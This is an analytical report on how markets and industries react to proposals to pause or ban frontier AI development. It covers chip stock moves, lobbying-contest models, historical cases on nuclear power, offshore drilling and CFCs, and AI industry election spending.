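Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, offered Roytburg an explanation for the split between chipmakers and their customers. He said Microsoft, Amazon and Google must keep building data centers to meet demand as long as AI keeps improving quickly. If progress slows, they can stop and collect the returns on what they own. "They'll just all stop building data centers and just digest what they have," he predicted.

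Luria compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic. Amazon kept using the ones it had, and its cash flow surged. A hyperscaler's revenue could likewise rise while its capital spending fell. That would hurt suppliers such as Nvidia and CoreWeave, which would lose revenue if Microsoft spent less on new capacity.

David Wagner, a fund manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, made a similar point about the whole market in Liu Yanan (2026), *综述丨人工智能股大跌拖累美国股指走低*. He thought slower growth in capital spending might hurt earnings but would improve free cash flow, the money a company has left after paying for its investments. Accountants spread the cost of a chip over several years, so a company that stops buying chips has more cash immediately, but its reported costs fall only gradually.

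The analyst Dan Ives doubted that spending was in danger. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta, software companies and other developers would use the time to catch up. China was not slowing down either, and Z.AI, one of its leading AI labs, had raised another $5 billion that weekend.

Luria and Ives make different predictions mostly because they are describing different slowdowns. If only OpenAI and Anthropic slow down, their rivals have good reason to keep buying chips, as Ives expects. If every developer has to slow down, nobody can use the time to catch up at the frontier, and Luria's prediction becomes more plausible. Under an American law, Meta would have to slow down but Z.AI could continue, so chipmakers could sell less in America and perhaps more abroad, if export rules allowed it.

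Luria doubted that a slowdown had begun. He thought either everyone would race or everyone would agree to slow, and no lab had announced a moratorium on training. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down," he said. If most investors shared his doubts, Monday's prices reflected only a small chance of a real slowdown, and its full effect on chipmakers would be much larger.

How much a slowdown would reduce demand for AI chips depends on what customers use them for. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein told investors not to worry too much, according to Caixin's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌* (2026). They argued that a slowdown is different from a pause, and that demand for AI chips now comes more from running models than from training them. Chip industry sources also expected demand to keep rising, as Liu (2026) reported in *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand*. They had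 an obvious interest in saying so, but chips were in short supply at the time. Bernstein's argument implies that a pause in training would hurt Nvidia much less than a law that took existing models off the market.

### Why did the proposed ban not move prices?

On Thursday 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill, which would immediately halt AI training by Nvidia's customers and possibly force them to dissolve. Nvidia's market value still rose about 1%, from $5.49 trillion at the close on 27 August to $5.55 trillion on 4 September, the day after the announcement, according to Yicai.

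This is a rough test, because prices eight days apart could hide a small fall on the day itself. AI shares could also have risen because OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September and Nvidia had just forecast revenue growth of about 70% for its 2028 financial year. Still, Nvidia probably would not have ended the week worth more than before if investors had thought the bill had a serious chance of passing.

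The lack of a fall does not mean that investors would be indifferent to the law. If the act would halve Nvidia's value, and the announcement raised the act's chance of passing by one percentage point, Nvidia should lose 0.5% of its value, or about $28 billion. Normal daily price movements can easily hide a change of that size. Over the next five sessions, the shares fell by an average of 1.7% a day.

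Investors must have been indifferent to the bill because they thought it was very unlikely to pass. Shareholders who sold Nvidia because three executives favored going more slowly could hardly think that the bill's immediate, compulsory pause in advanced development would do no harm. Their indifference would make more sense if the bill only banned superintelligence, since they might have attached no value to superintelligence. The bill does face "long odds" in a Republican Congress, whereas Amodei and Altman run companies that could slow down without waiting for Congress to act.

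A company's lobbyists may reason in the same way, so quiet from an industry is poor evidence that it could live with the law.

### Different investors, different losses

The main danger for chip shareholders is that a slowdown would reduce data center construction. Emmanuel Cau, head of European equity strategy at Barclays, told Yicai that investors were asking whether capital spending would fall, or grow more slowly, for the sake of AI safety. Charu Chanana, chief investment strategist at Saxo Markets in Singapore, expected projects already under way to protect suppliers of memory, networking, cooling and power equipment, according to Securities Times' *深夜全线跳水* (2026). Investors still sold shares in some of these industries on Monday. Optical suppliers, whose parts connect the chips in a data center, fell roughly three to four times as much as Nvidia, and the power equipment makers Siemens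 Energy and Schneider Electric also fell.

Lenders can quickly lose confidence in a neocloud, as prices in October showed. On 8 October, CoreWeave's shares fell 7% and those of its competitor Nebius fell 6%, while cloud software stocks hardly moved. Moadel (2026), in *CoreWeave Sinks 7% as Financed AI Buildout Names Sell Off*, attributed the difference to how these companies had paid for their expansion. A week later, CoreWeave's bonds were trading at prices that usually signal distress, and its shares had fallen by a quarter in a week, according to Bloomberg's *‘All of this is going to pass’* (2026).

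On 30 October CoreWeave fell another 11% after Microsoft and Alphabet gave surprising signals about their spending, as Moadel reported in *CoreWeave Sinks 11%, Nebius Tumbles 9%* (2026). Luria described a similar situation, but with a slowdown as the cause rather than commercial caution. The fall suggests that neoclouds and their lenders should fear even a mild measure if it gives hyperscalers a reason to rent or build less.

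Venture investors with large stakes in one developer are heavily exposed to a slowdown. SoftBank is the easiest to observe because its shares trade every day. They fell 10.7%, about three times as much as Nvidia's. But over the weekend, Altman had also told Fortune that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to go public, which postponed a large payout to SoftBank and other early investors. The fall therefore overstates what SoftBank's shareholders expected to lose from slower development.

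inews24 reported that Altman called an OpenAI listing in 2026 unwise. Xinhua linked the delay to the safety debate, but Altman could have had purely financial reasons, given how badly chip shares had done in July. The delay may affect how OpenAI responds to a pause. A private company has no daily share price to fall when its chief executive endorses a pause, and it answers to fewer shareholders. But OpenAI must keep raising money from a small number of very large investors, who have much to lose if growth stops.

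Anthropic went ahead with its listing. In September it was seeking to raise up to $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion, and Nvidia was considering an investment of up to $10 billion, according to a Reuters report that Securities Times summarized. In November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. AI shares had fallen a long way in between, so the lower figures are weak evidence of how Amodei's essay affected investors. They still put a record sum into a company whose chief executive had publicly asked for slower development two months earlier, which suggests that they either did not mind a slowdown or did not believe it would happen.

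Diversified investors, such as pension and index funds, lost little on 14 September. The S&P 500 lost 0.5%, though more of its members rose than fell. A fund that owned the whole index lost money on Nvidia and made some of it back on Alphabet, Adobe and CrowdStrike.

Such a fund also has much more reason than a chip investor to want limits, because it owns a share of nearly every large company and would suffer from any AI disaster that damaged the whole economy. Suppose slower development would cost the fund 2% of its portfolio, but would make a crisis that destroyed half the portfolio five percentage points less likely. The reduced risk is worth 2.5% of the portfolio, which is more than the slowdown costs. An investor who holds only chip shares, and would lose 20% from the slowdown, would lose more than the reduced risk is worth.

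This reasoning works for a banking crisis or a huge cyberattack. It is less useful for human extinction, because no portfolio would pay out afterwards and a fund that compares only financial returns has no good way to count that loss. Fund managers may also be slow to campaign for limits when clients judge them each quarter against an index full of AI companies.

In public, investors talked mostly about prices. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, thought the calls for a slowdown might put some short-term pressure on AI shares but would probably not end their long rise. He wasn't sure that other companies would accept their current rankings and slow down while the technology was changing so fast. Billy Leung, a strategist at Global X, thought an agreement among three chief executives would not change how much money went into chips and power. If new capabilities arrived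 a little later while customers kept adopting AI, he said, companies could shift from spending on construction to earning from what they had built. Chanana thought more careful development might make the AI opportunity last longer.

Those three could accept pacing, at least as investors, but none of them was asking legislators for a limit, and none discussed a ban or a complete halt. Shareholders can also put resolutions to a vote at a company's annual meeting. But at Meta, Alphabet and Anthropic, founders control enough votes to defeat a resolution that other shareholders support, so a failed resolution would be weak evidence of what investors as a whole want.

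### The falls of October and November

Just before the September fall, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026) reported a common view that any weakness might be short-lived. Nvidia's value peaked in October, according to *Stocks sink as Jensen Huang sugar high fades* (Bomey, 2026), so the company had made up its September loss within weeks. AI shares fell much further in the autumn, for reasons that had little to do with limits.

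The chip index then fell for eight straight sessions up to 16 October, its longest losing streak since 2008. Investors worried that AI spending was unsustainable at higher borrowing costs. The same worry about spending had driven the fall in July, well before Amodei's essay.

In November a scandal at Nvidia added to the problem. The Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, fell nearly 12% after Jensen Huang left as Nvidia's chief executive. Shares recovered only briefly when he returned on 23 November, and Nvidia and Anthropic both closed sharply lower the next day. CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026) described "lingering questions over the AI boom". On 25 November AI infrastructure shares fell again while Anthropic rose (Deutscher, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*, 2026). Bomey attributed the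 continuing weakness to unanswered questions about Huang, doubts that AI investment would pay off, and the prospect of higher interest rates.

Fear of regulation may have made some investors quicker to sell, but it was at most a minor cause of the sell-off. By 25 November Nvidia had lost more than $2 trillion since its October peak, over 11 times the $177 billion it lost on 14 September. Ordinary doubts about whether customers would keep spending had cost its shareholders far more than the prospect of a slowdown. Those doubts had also left the neoclouds less able to survive a slowdown, since a company whose bonds already trade at distressed prices would struggle to borrow enough to get through a pause.

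## Do industries fight bans harder than suspensions?

If a permanent ban and a pause were equally likely to pass, and the ban would cost a company more, the company should put more effort into stopping the ban. But economists' models suggest that its effort would usually rise by less than the cost. In past disputes, companies sued within days over a six-month halt to offshore drilling, while one large manufacturer asked its government to bring forward the date of a permanent ban on ozone-destroying chemicals.

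### Why a few companies can outspend the public

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. People benefit from a law whether or not they helped to pass it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose a limit on AI were worth $100 to each of 100 million people, or $10 billion in total. Hardly anyone would spend a week lobbying for $100, but a single company that stood to lose $10 billion would hire lobbyists.

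Group size matters less than this account implies. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the mathematics of such struggles, shows that if every extra dollar is as easy to give as the last, the whole group spends only what one member would have spent alone. If giving becomes harder the more a person gives, a larger group spends more in total than a smaller one whose members care equally, although each member gives less. Small groups regain their advantage when the winners must divide the prize, because each member's share is then larger. If the prize is completely divided, the smaller group tries harder as long as the cost of effort rises less steeply than the square of the effort.

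AI companies therefore have an advantage over the public mainly because each has so much to lose, and only partly because there are few of them. Companies, too, can leave the lobbying to others. If Meta's lobbyists defeated a ban, Nvidia would benefit without paying for it. But Nvidia has enough at stake to make lobbying worthwhile even if nobody else contributed.

### How spending responds to the stake

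Gordon Tullock, another economist, devised a simple model of a contest that two sides try to win by spending money. Here an industry wants to block a law and campaigners want to pass it. Each side's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. If the industry spends x, the campaigners spend y, and the law would cost the industry V₁, the industry's expected benefit from lobbying is

V₁ × x/(x + y) − x

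The industry should keep spending until another dollar would improve this result by nothing, which happens when V₁y/(x + y)² = 1. The campaigners, to whom the law is worth V₂, should stop when V₂x/(x + y)² = 1. Together the two conditions mean that x/y = V₁/V₂, so the two sides spend in proportion to their stakes. The industry spends

V₁²V₂/(V₁ + V₂)²

and its chance of blocking the law is V₁/(V₁ + V₂).

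In the earlier example, a two-year pause that delayed only the profits from superintelligence cost about a fifth as much as a ban. The table therefore uses a stake of 20 for the pause and 100 for the ban.

| Industry's stake | Campaigners' stake | Industry spends | Campaigners spend | Chance of blocking the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 100 | 20 | 13.9 | 2.8 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 19.2 | 0.4 | 98% |
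| 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% |

When the industry's stake rises from 20 to 100, its spending less than triples, from 5 to 13.9. Discouraged campaigners cut their spending, so the industry can win more often without raising its own in proportion to its stake. However much it had to lose, the industry would never spend more than 20, because the campaigners would not spend enough to make that worthwhile. Some campaigners might give up altogether. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) cites a result by Hillman and Riley that unequal stakes can keep contenders with less to gain out of a contest, which may explain why so few groups lobby on most issues.

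If campaigners also care five times as much about a ban as about a pause, each side spends 25 and opposition rises in proportion to the stake. People who think superintelligence could kill everyone might well value a permanent ban that highly, so the industry's spending could rise by more than the second row implies, though these campaigners may not have the money to act on their view.

Spending also depends on how likely the law is to pass. Corchón describes a version of the model in which each side begins with an advantage or disadvantage. If both sides have the same stake V, and the law would pass with probability q when they spent equally, each side spends Vq(1 − q). For a given stake, spending is highest when the outcome is most uncertain. A ban with a stake of 100 and a 5% chance of passing would lead each side to spend 4.75, while a pause with a stake of 20 and an even chance would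 lead each to spend 5. An industry could thus spend slightly more fighting the pause, even though the ban would hurt it five times as much.

If the chance of a ban rose to 20%, spending would increase to 16. As a result, few companies may oppose a ban now and many may oppose it later, even if none of them changes its mind about it. At a chance of 95%, spending would fall to 4.75. The model leaves out what a company might do instead when a law is nearly certain, such as asking for money or a later start date.

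### What companies spent on a climate bill

In 2009 the US House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The bill failed in the Senate the following year. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on it, about 14% of all US lobbying expenditure in 2009 and 2010, according to Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy*.

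Meng and his fellow economist Ashwin Rode looked for a connection between each company's spending and its stake. A company's share price reflects both the size of a possible loss and its likelihood. In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, Meng and Rode (2019) separated the two by using the prices of bets on whether the bill would pass, which showed its chances from day to day. If those chances rose by ten percentage points and a company's shares fell by 1% more than the market's movement could explain, investors expected the law to cost the company about 10% of its value. This method did not rely on what companies said about the bill.

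They then compared these estimates with the companies' lobbying records. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from Rode's institute at the University of Chicago, reports that the more a company stood to gain or lose, the more it spent. Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford were among the expected losers. Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, reports that some of the biggest spenders stood to gain, including General Electric and the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric.

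The expected winners outspent the expected losers but had less influence. Meng and Rode estimated that the bill would have had a 55% chance of passing without any lobbying, and that lobbying on both sides reduced this to 42%. They told Gabbatiss that the expected losers might have been better at organizing, gathering information or lobbying on related issues, but that they lacked the data to tell which. The Senate's rules probably also helped opponents, who needed only to keep the bill short of the votes to end debate. Democrats lost the majority that could have guaranteed those votes.

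The evidence that stakes drive spending is stronger than the evidence for the 13-point effect. Nobody could observe what would have happened without lobbying, so Meng and Rode calculated the effect from a model much like Tullock's. They also found that extra lobbying had diminishing returns, according to emLab, Meng's research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In the abstract of an earlier version, Rode put companies' average return on lobbying at more than 400%. If most of that return came from the first dollars spent, companies could have earned it and still had little reason to spend more.

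For AI, these findings suggest that companies would spend more to fight a costlier measure, and that its opponents would get more for their money than its supporters. But every company was lobbying on the same bill, so the findings compare large and small stakes and don't test whether permanent rules draw more opposition than temporary ones. A large lobbying budget also doesn't prove that a company is opposed. Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch (2016), in *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying*, proposed that both the cleanest and the dirtiest firms lobby heavily on climate policy, while those in the middle lobby less.

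### Germany's nuclear operators faced both measures

Germany allows a direct comparison because the same companies faced a temporary halt and then a permanent one in 2011. Four days after the earthquake and tsunami that caused the Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan, the German government declared a three-month moratorium, according to World Nuclear News' *RWE appeals against German moratorium*. Eight reactors stayed offline during safety checks. In July, parliament set final closing dates for all the country's nuclear plants, the last of them at the end of 2022. This reversed a law from the previous year that had extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years (Wilhelm and Grittmann, 2016).

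RWE was the only utility to sue promptly over the moratorium. It went to court on 1 April, saying that the shutdown had no legal basis and that RWE had to protect its shareholders' interests, though it supported the safety checks, according to AFP's *German energy giant sues government* (2011). Its larger rival E.ON had decided not to sue, according to AFP's *RWE to challenge German nuclear shutdown order* (2011). A third utility, EnBW, questioned the moratorium's legality but said it would not go to court.

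RWE won because the court in Kassel found that the state government of Hesse had ordered the shutdown without the required hearing and justification. E.ON and EnBW then changed their minds and made their own claims in 2014. The three companies sought a total of €875 million, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Legal disputes over nuclear phase out*. EnBW lost, and the court in that case pointed out that the company had promised in 2011 not to sue, according to World Nuclear News' *German court rejects EnBW's nuclear compensation claim*.

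E.ON, RWE, the Swedish state-owned utility Vattenfall and the company that ran the Krümmel plant challenged Germany's permanent nuclear phase-out in the Federal Constitutional Court. OGEL's *Constitutional Court judgement re Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016) lists the complainants, and EnBW is not among them. Clean Energy Wire estimated that the companies could claim more than €15 billion if they won, about 17 times what they sought for the moratorium. Vattenfall also took Germany to international arbitration.

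Three utilities thus eventually sued over each measure, though not the same three. They demanded far more money over the phase-out, which took away years of electricity sales, than over the moratorium, which took away three months. The suits also differed in timing. During the moratorium the government was still reconsidering its nuclear policy, and a utility that sued might have annoyed the ministers who were about to decide its future. E.ON and EnBW had less reason to hold back once that decision had gone against them. EnBW was also in an awkward position because Baden-Württemberg, the state it later sued, owned 46% of it.

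Similarly, if Congress imposed a pause while it drafted permanent rules, an AI developer might keep quiet to preserve its influence over those rules. It might still seek compensation from the government afterwards.

The utilities also seem to have cared more about payment than about reversing the phase-out. Vattenfall said it was contesting only the decision to close its plants without compensation, not Germany's move away from nuclear power. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the law but found that part of it violated the companies' property rights (*The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act*, 2016). The court later ruled that parliament's first attempt at a remedy had never taken effect (*The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act*, 2020).

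In March 2021 the German government finally agreed to pay €2.428 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German govt decides amended nuclear law settles disputes plant operators*. Most of the money was for electricity that RWE and Vattenfall could no longer generate in their own plants, and the rest was for investments that lost value when parliament withdrew the extension. The companies dropped all their lawsuits, including Vattenfall's arbitration, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The closing dates did not change, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*.

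Germany paid about 16% of the possible €15 billion to end a decade of lawsuits without weakening its ban. Vattenfall's chief executive, Anna Borg, welcomed the end of "many years of costly and time-consuming disputes" in a statement that S&P Global quoted.

AI companies would find it harder to make such a claim. The utilities owned working reactors, and German law had allotted each of them a quantity of electricity that a court could value. No law entitles OpenAI to build superintelligence, and a judge would have trouble valuing profits from a product that does not exist. A developer could show a more concrete loss if a law took its current models off the market or left its data centers idle. It could also threaten to move its research abroad, which a utility cannot do with a reactor.

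### Fierce opposition to six months without drilling

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 workers and started a huge spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On 28 May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended drilling of new deepwater wells for six months, including work on 33 wells that already had permits.

Hornbeck Offshore Services sued ten days later. It owned vessels that served the rigs but did not drill for oil itself. The companies that joined its lawsuit two days later ran shipyards, supply boats and support services on shore. Together they employed more than 11,875 people. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, the judge, Feldman (2010), recorded that one group of shipyards had earned half its 2009 income from building and repairing vessels, including deepwater support ships.

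At least 19 oil companies other than BP were operating deepwater rigs at the time, yet their suppliers brought this case. An oil company can still sell its oil after a halt ends, whereas a ship owner never recovers the rent lost while the ship sat idle. The suppliers also did not depend on Salazar's department for drilling permits, so they may have felt freer to sue.

Feldman blocked the moratorium on 22 June, less than four weeks after it began. He found that the suppliers had already lost contracts and would lose more. Rigs were likely to leave for other parts of the world, which could have prolonged the damage well beyond six months. But he mainly objected that the government had not explained why it needed to stop everyone. It had not shown that the other rigs were dangerous, or considered suspending each one only until it met the new safety rules.

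The government had also mishandled its evidence. Its report gave the impression that a panel of engineers had approved the moratorium, but eight of the experts said publicly that they disagreed with a blanket halt. The draft they reviewed had covered only exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet, while the final order set the threshold at 500 feet. The report also gave no estimate of how long the safety improvements would take, so companies had little basis for believing six months would be enough.

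On 8 July an appeals court refused to reinstate the moratorium, according to ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010). Four days later Salazar issued a new one, so the suppliers still faced a halt after winning twice in court.

A neocloud is in much the same position as Hornbeck, because it loses income as soon as its customers stop work. It might therefore sue over a pause before any frontier developer did, particularly if developers wanted to stay on good terms with their regulator. An AI agency that stopped training above 10²⁵ operations would also face a complaint like the experts' about 500 and 1,000 feet, and would have to explain why it had not chosen 10²⁶.

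That legal argument works only against an agency, because courts can block an agency's order as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency fails to justify it. Congress does not have to justify its laws in the same way, so companies would need other grounds to challenge a pause written into law, such as the one in Sanders's bill. They could still use Hornbeck's argument against any rules that Sanders's proposed department later wrote.

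Hornbeck's lawsuit shows that a short halt to deepwater drilling can provoke fierce resistance. Salazar never proposed a permanent ban, so we can't tell from this case whether one would have provoked more, though Hornbeck would presumably have fought it at least as hard.

### DuPont and the end of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans, insulating foam and electronics. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. The American company DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs in the mid-1970s, promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. It also asked legislators to wait two or three years for better evidence, and warned of the cost to an industry that employed 200,000 Americans,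 according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

DuPont's promise resembles those that AI companies have made to stop if their technology becomes too dangerous. DuPont took 13 years to keep it, and spent much of that time opposing limits. In 1980 it helped found a trade association to fight a proposed extension of US rules on CFCs.

After an early US ban on most uses of CFCs in aerosols, American producers lost an estimated 20% of the global market, while European companies kept selling CFCs for spray cans. The US industry was left with too many factories and could not raise its prices. DuPont's scientists had identified several possible replacements by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Customers would not pay more while they could still buy cheap CFCs, so DuPont stopped funding the research.

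In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont's managers came to believe that strict American regulation was inevitable, and in September 1986 the company publicly supported international limits. By then it made little money from its main CFCs. It expected to sell the substitutes for five to ten times as much, with fewer competitors, because they were harder to make. Only governments could create that market, by taking the cheaper CFCs off sale. Refrigerator buyers would barely notice the increase, since the coolant was a small part of the price.

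DuPont still wanted to phase out CFCs slowly, over 20 or 30 years, while US regulators favored doing so within ten. It supported the 1987 Montreal Protocol, an international treaty requiring a 50% cut, partly because American officials could assure it that European producers would gain no advantage. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that the evidence did not yet point to a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to *Du Pont*, a critical history by Greenpeace.

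Later that month a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The company said it had acted on the science, and one executive testified that nobody discussed the financial effect that week. Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont had already settled the commercial question in 1986. Both accounts could be true, since a company that has already planned for a new market can respond quickly to bad news about the old one.

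DuPont said that CFC replacements for key uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. ACHR News' *Still developing environmentally safer refrigerants* reports that the company's researchers had filed 20 patents for one family of substitutes by the end of 1989, and that it began selling them in 1991. That year DuPont executives encouraged the US government to speed up the phase-out. President George H. W. Bush then moved the American deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995.

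A temporary ban would probably have been worse for DuPont than a permanent one. DuPont had to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in each substitute, and it could not have expected to recover that money if cheap CFCs were due to return in five years. Its customers would have had more reason to make do with old stocks until the ban ended instead of buying new equipment.

DuPont's plan only partly worked. Congress taxed the extra profits that producers earned as CFCs became scarce, and scheduled an eventual ban on the most widely used substitute. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water, or to skip the cleaning, so DuPont lost its most profitable remaining market. An AI company that supported a ban hoping to sell something else would run similar risks.

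Frontier AI companies are less likely to drop their opposition to a ban than DuPont was with CFCs. DuPont gave up a mature product with poor margins, and it had many other products. Anthropic would be giving up the future of a business that is still growing fast. Google and Microsoft are more like DuPont because they make large profits from advertising and software.

Substitutes also work differently in AI. Refrigerators need some kind of coolant, so the ban on CFCs forced customers to pay for a different coolant. Nobody yet depends on superintelligence, so a narrow ban on it would let AI companies keep selling their current, less capable systems but would not force customers to pay more for them.

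Companies that used CFCs also had influence, and *Business Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) argues that it grew once governments began to carry out the treaty. Banks, hospitals and software firms that had built current AI models into their work might likewise accept a ban on superintelligence but strongly oppose a law that took those models away.

### What mattered besides duration

The German figures suggest that companies fight a permanent measure harder than a temporary one when other things are equal, and the Waxman-Markey study gives a reason to expect this, but other things were seldom equal. A ship owner with loans to repay could lose more from six months without work than a chemical company lost from giving up a product forever. Duration affects opposition mainly by changing how much a company stands to lose, which also depends on its debts and other products.

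Certainty about a ban can increase opposition or reduce it. A ban that is very unlikely to pass may attract little lobbying, and lobbying should increase as its chances improve. Once companies think a measure is inevitable, they have more reason to bargain over its terms, as the German utilities did when they asked for money and DuPont did when it sought a longer transition and equal treatment of its rivals. A certain end date also helps companies that have something else to sell, because they can plan their investments around it. A neocloud with nothing else to rent out would only go bankrupt sooner if a ban on its customers' work were certain.

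The three cases share a bias, because each government acted after a disaster or an alarming discovery, when the public was frightened and companies had reason to look cooperative. Lawmakers are proposing to ban superintelligence before anyone has built it. Without a disaster to point to, they should expect the industry to act more like DuPont in 1980, when it was organizing against new rules, than DuPont in 1988.

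Substitutes have a better record than compensation of softening opposition in these cases. DuPont changed sides without any compensation and didn't switch back even after Congress taxed its profits. Germany's payments ended the lawsuits but came ten years too late to make the utilities more willing to accept the 2011 phase-out. Meng and Rode calculated that promising more free emission permits to the companies that opposed Waxman-Markey would have reduced their lobbying and improved the bill's chances. Such a promise would have to come before the vote, and companies would have to believe the government would keep it.

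## What has the AI industry done so far against proposed limits?

The AI industry has spent its largest known sums on fights over state safety laws and chip exports. Those rules were fairly mild, but they either became law or had a real chance of doing so. A national halt to data center construction or a ban on superintelligence would cost companies far more, but neither has come close to passing, so companies have had little reason to spend heavily against them. Their spending so far is therefore a better guide to which limits they took seriously than to which would hurt them most.

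### State safety laws

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans and build in a way to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over some disasters. Anthropic first asked for changes, then said the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its drawbacks.

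A milder California law, SB 53, followed in 2025. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it and Newsom signed it. New York's RAISE Act, which became law that December, is similar.

Anthropic grew more supportive of the California rules as they became milder, which suggests that strictness matters. Permanence seems to have mattered much less. SB 53 has no end date, but a company can accept a permanent law that only requires it to publish a document each year.

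Many companies and investors turned to Congress, which can override state laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year bar on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described a single national framework as the central demand behind the industry's election spending. Companies argue that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and help China. In late 2025 a new advocacy group, Build American AI, was preparing a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation (Axios, *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025).

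The companies that want a national framework expect its rules to be light, but it could last as long as any ban. They evidently don't object to an AI law just because it is permanent.

### Two rival election funds

Build American AI is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC that launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. Fortune (2025) reported that the super PAC planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

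The fund copied a method from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 a crypto super PAC called Fairshake raised a huge sum and spent it opposing candidates who favored strict rules and supporting friendly candidates in both parties. One of Leading the Future's two leaders is also a spokesman for Fairshake. The method works partly through fear, since a legislator who has seen a colleague lose may drop a bill without anyone spending money against it.

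A rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, 2026, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). Anthropic has given it $40 million in two donations (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Such a gift can still help in elections indirectly by letting the nonprofit save other donors' money for them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, personally gave the network $1 million.

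Sledge found from federal election records that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of it, or 42%, for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for a Democratic seat in Congress. Stan's total is slightly higher, with over $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him.

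Bores finished second in June, but Leading the Future gained little from his defeat because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The race was also a weak warning to other legislators, because the AI law that made Bores a target also attracted supporters who spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future.

### The retreat before November

The pro-AI super PAC Leading the Future had $31.5 million at the end of June, after transferring $20 million to affiliated groups, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It then spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million. Shortly before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

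Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool, an industry critic at Public Citizen, a nonprofit that campaigns against corporate influence, said the companies had underestimated public anger about data centers and job losses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar point in October, saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

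The results gave him some support. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general election race. The Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, won the seat after nicknaming Graham "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans that either network backed in the closest races also lost. Because Republicans funded by both sides of the AI debate lost, a general swing against their party probably explains more of these defeats than AI does.

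AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats during the election cycle, Stan reported. In competitive races, most of the combined money from AI and crypto groups went to losing candidates, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Fairshake, one of these groups, said its candidates had won 86 of 93 races, but White notes that it had put money into 74 races where its candidate was already the favorite and won 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

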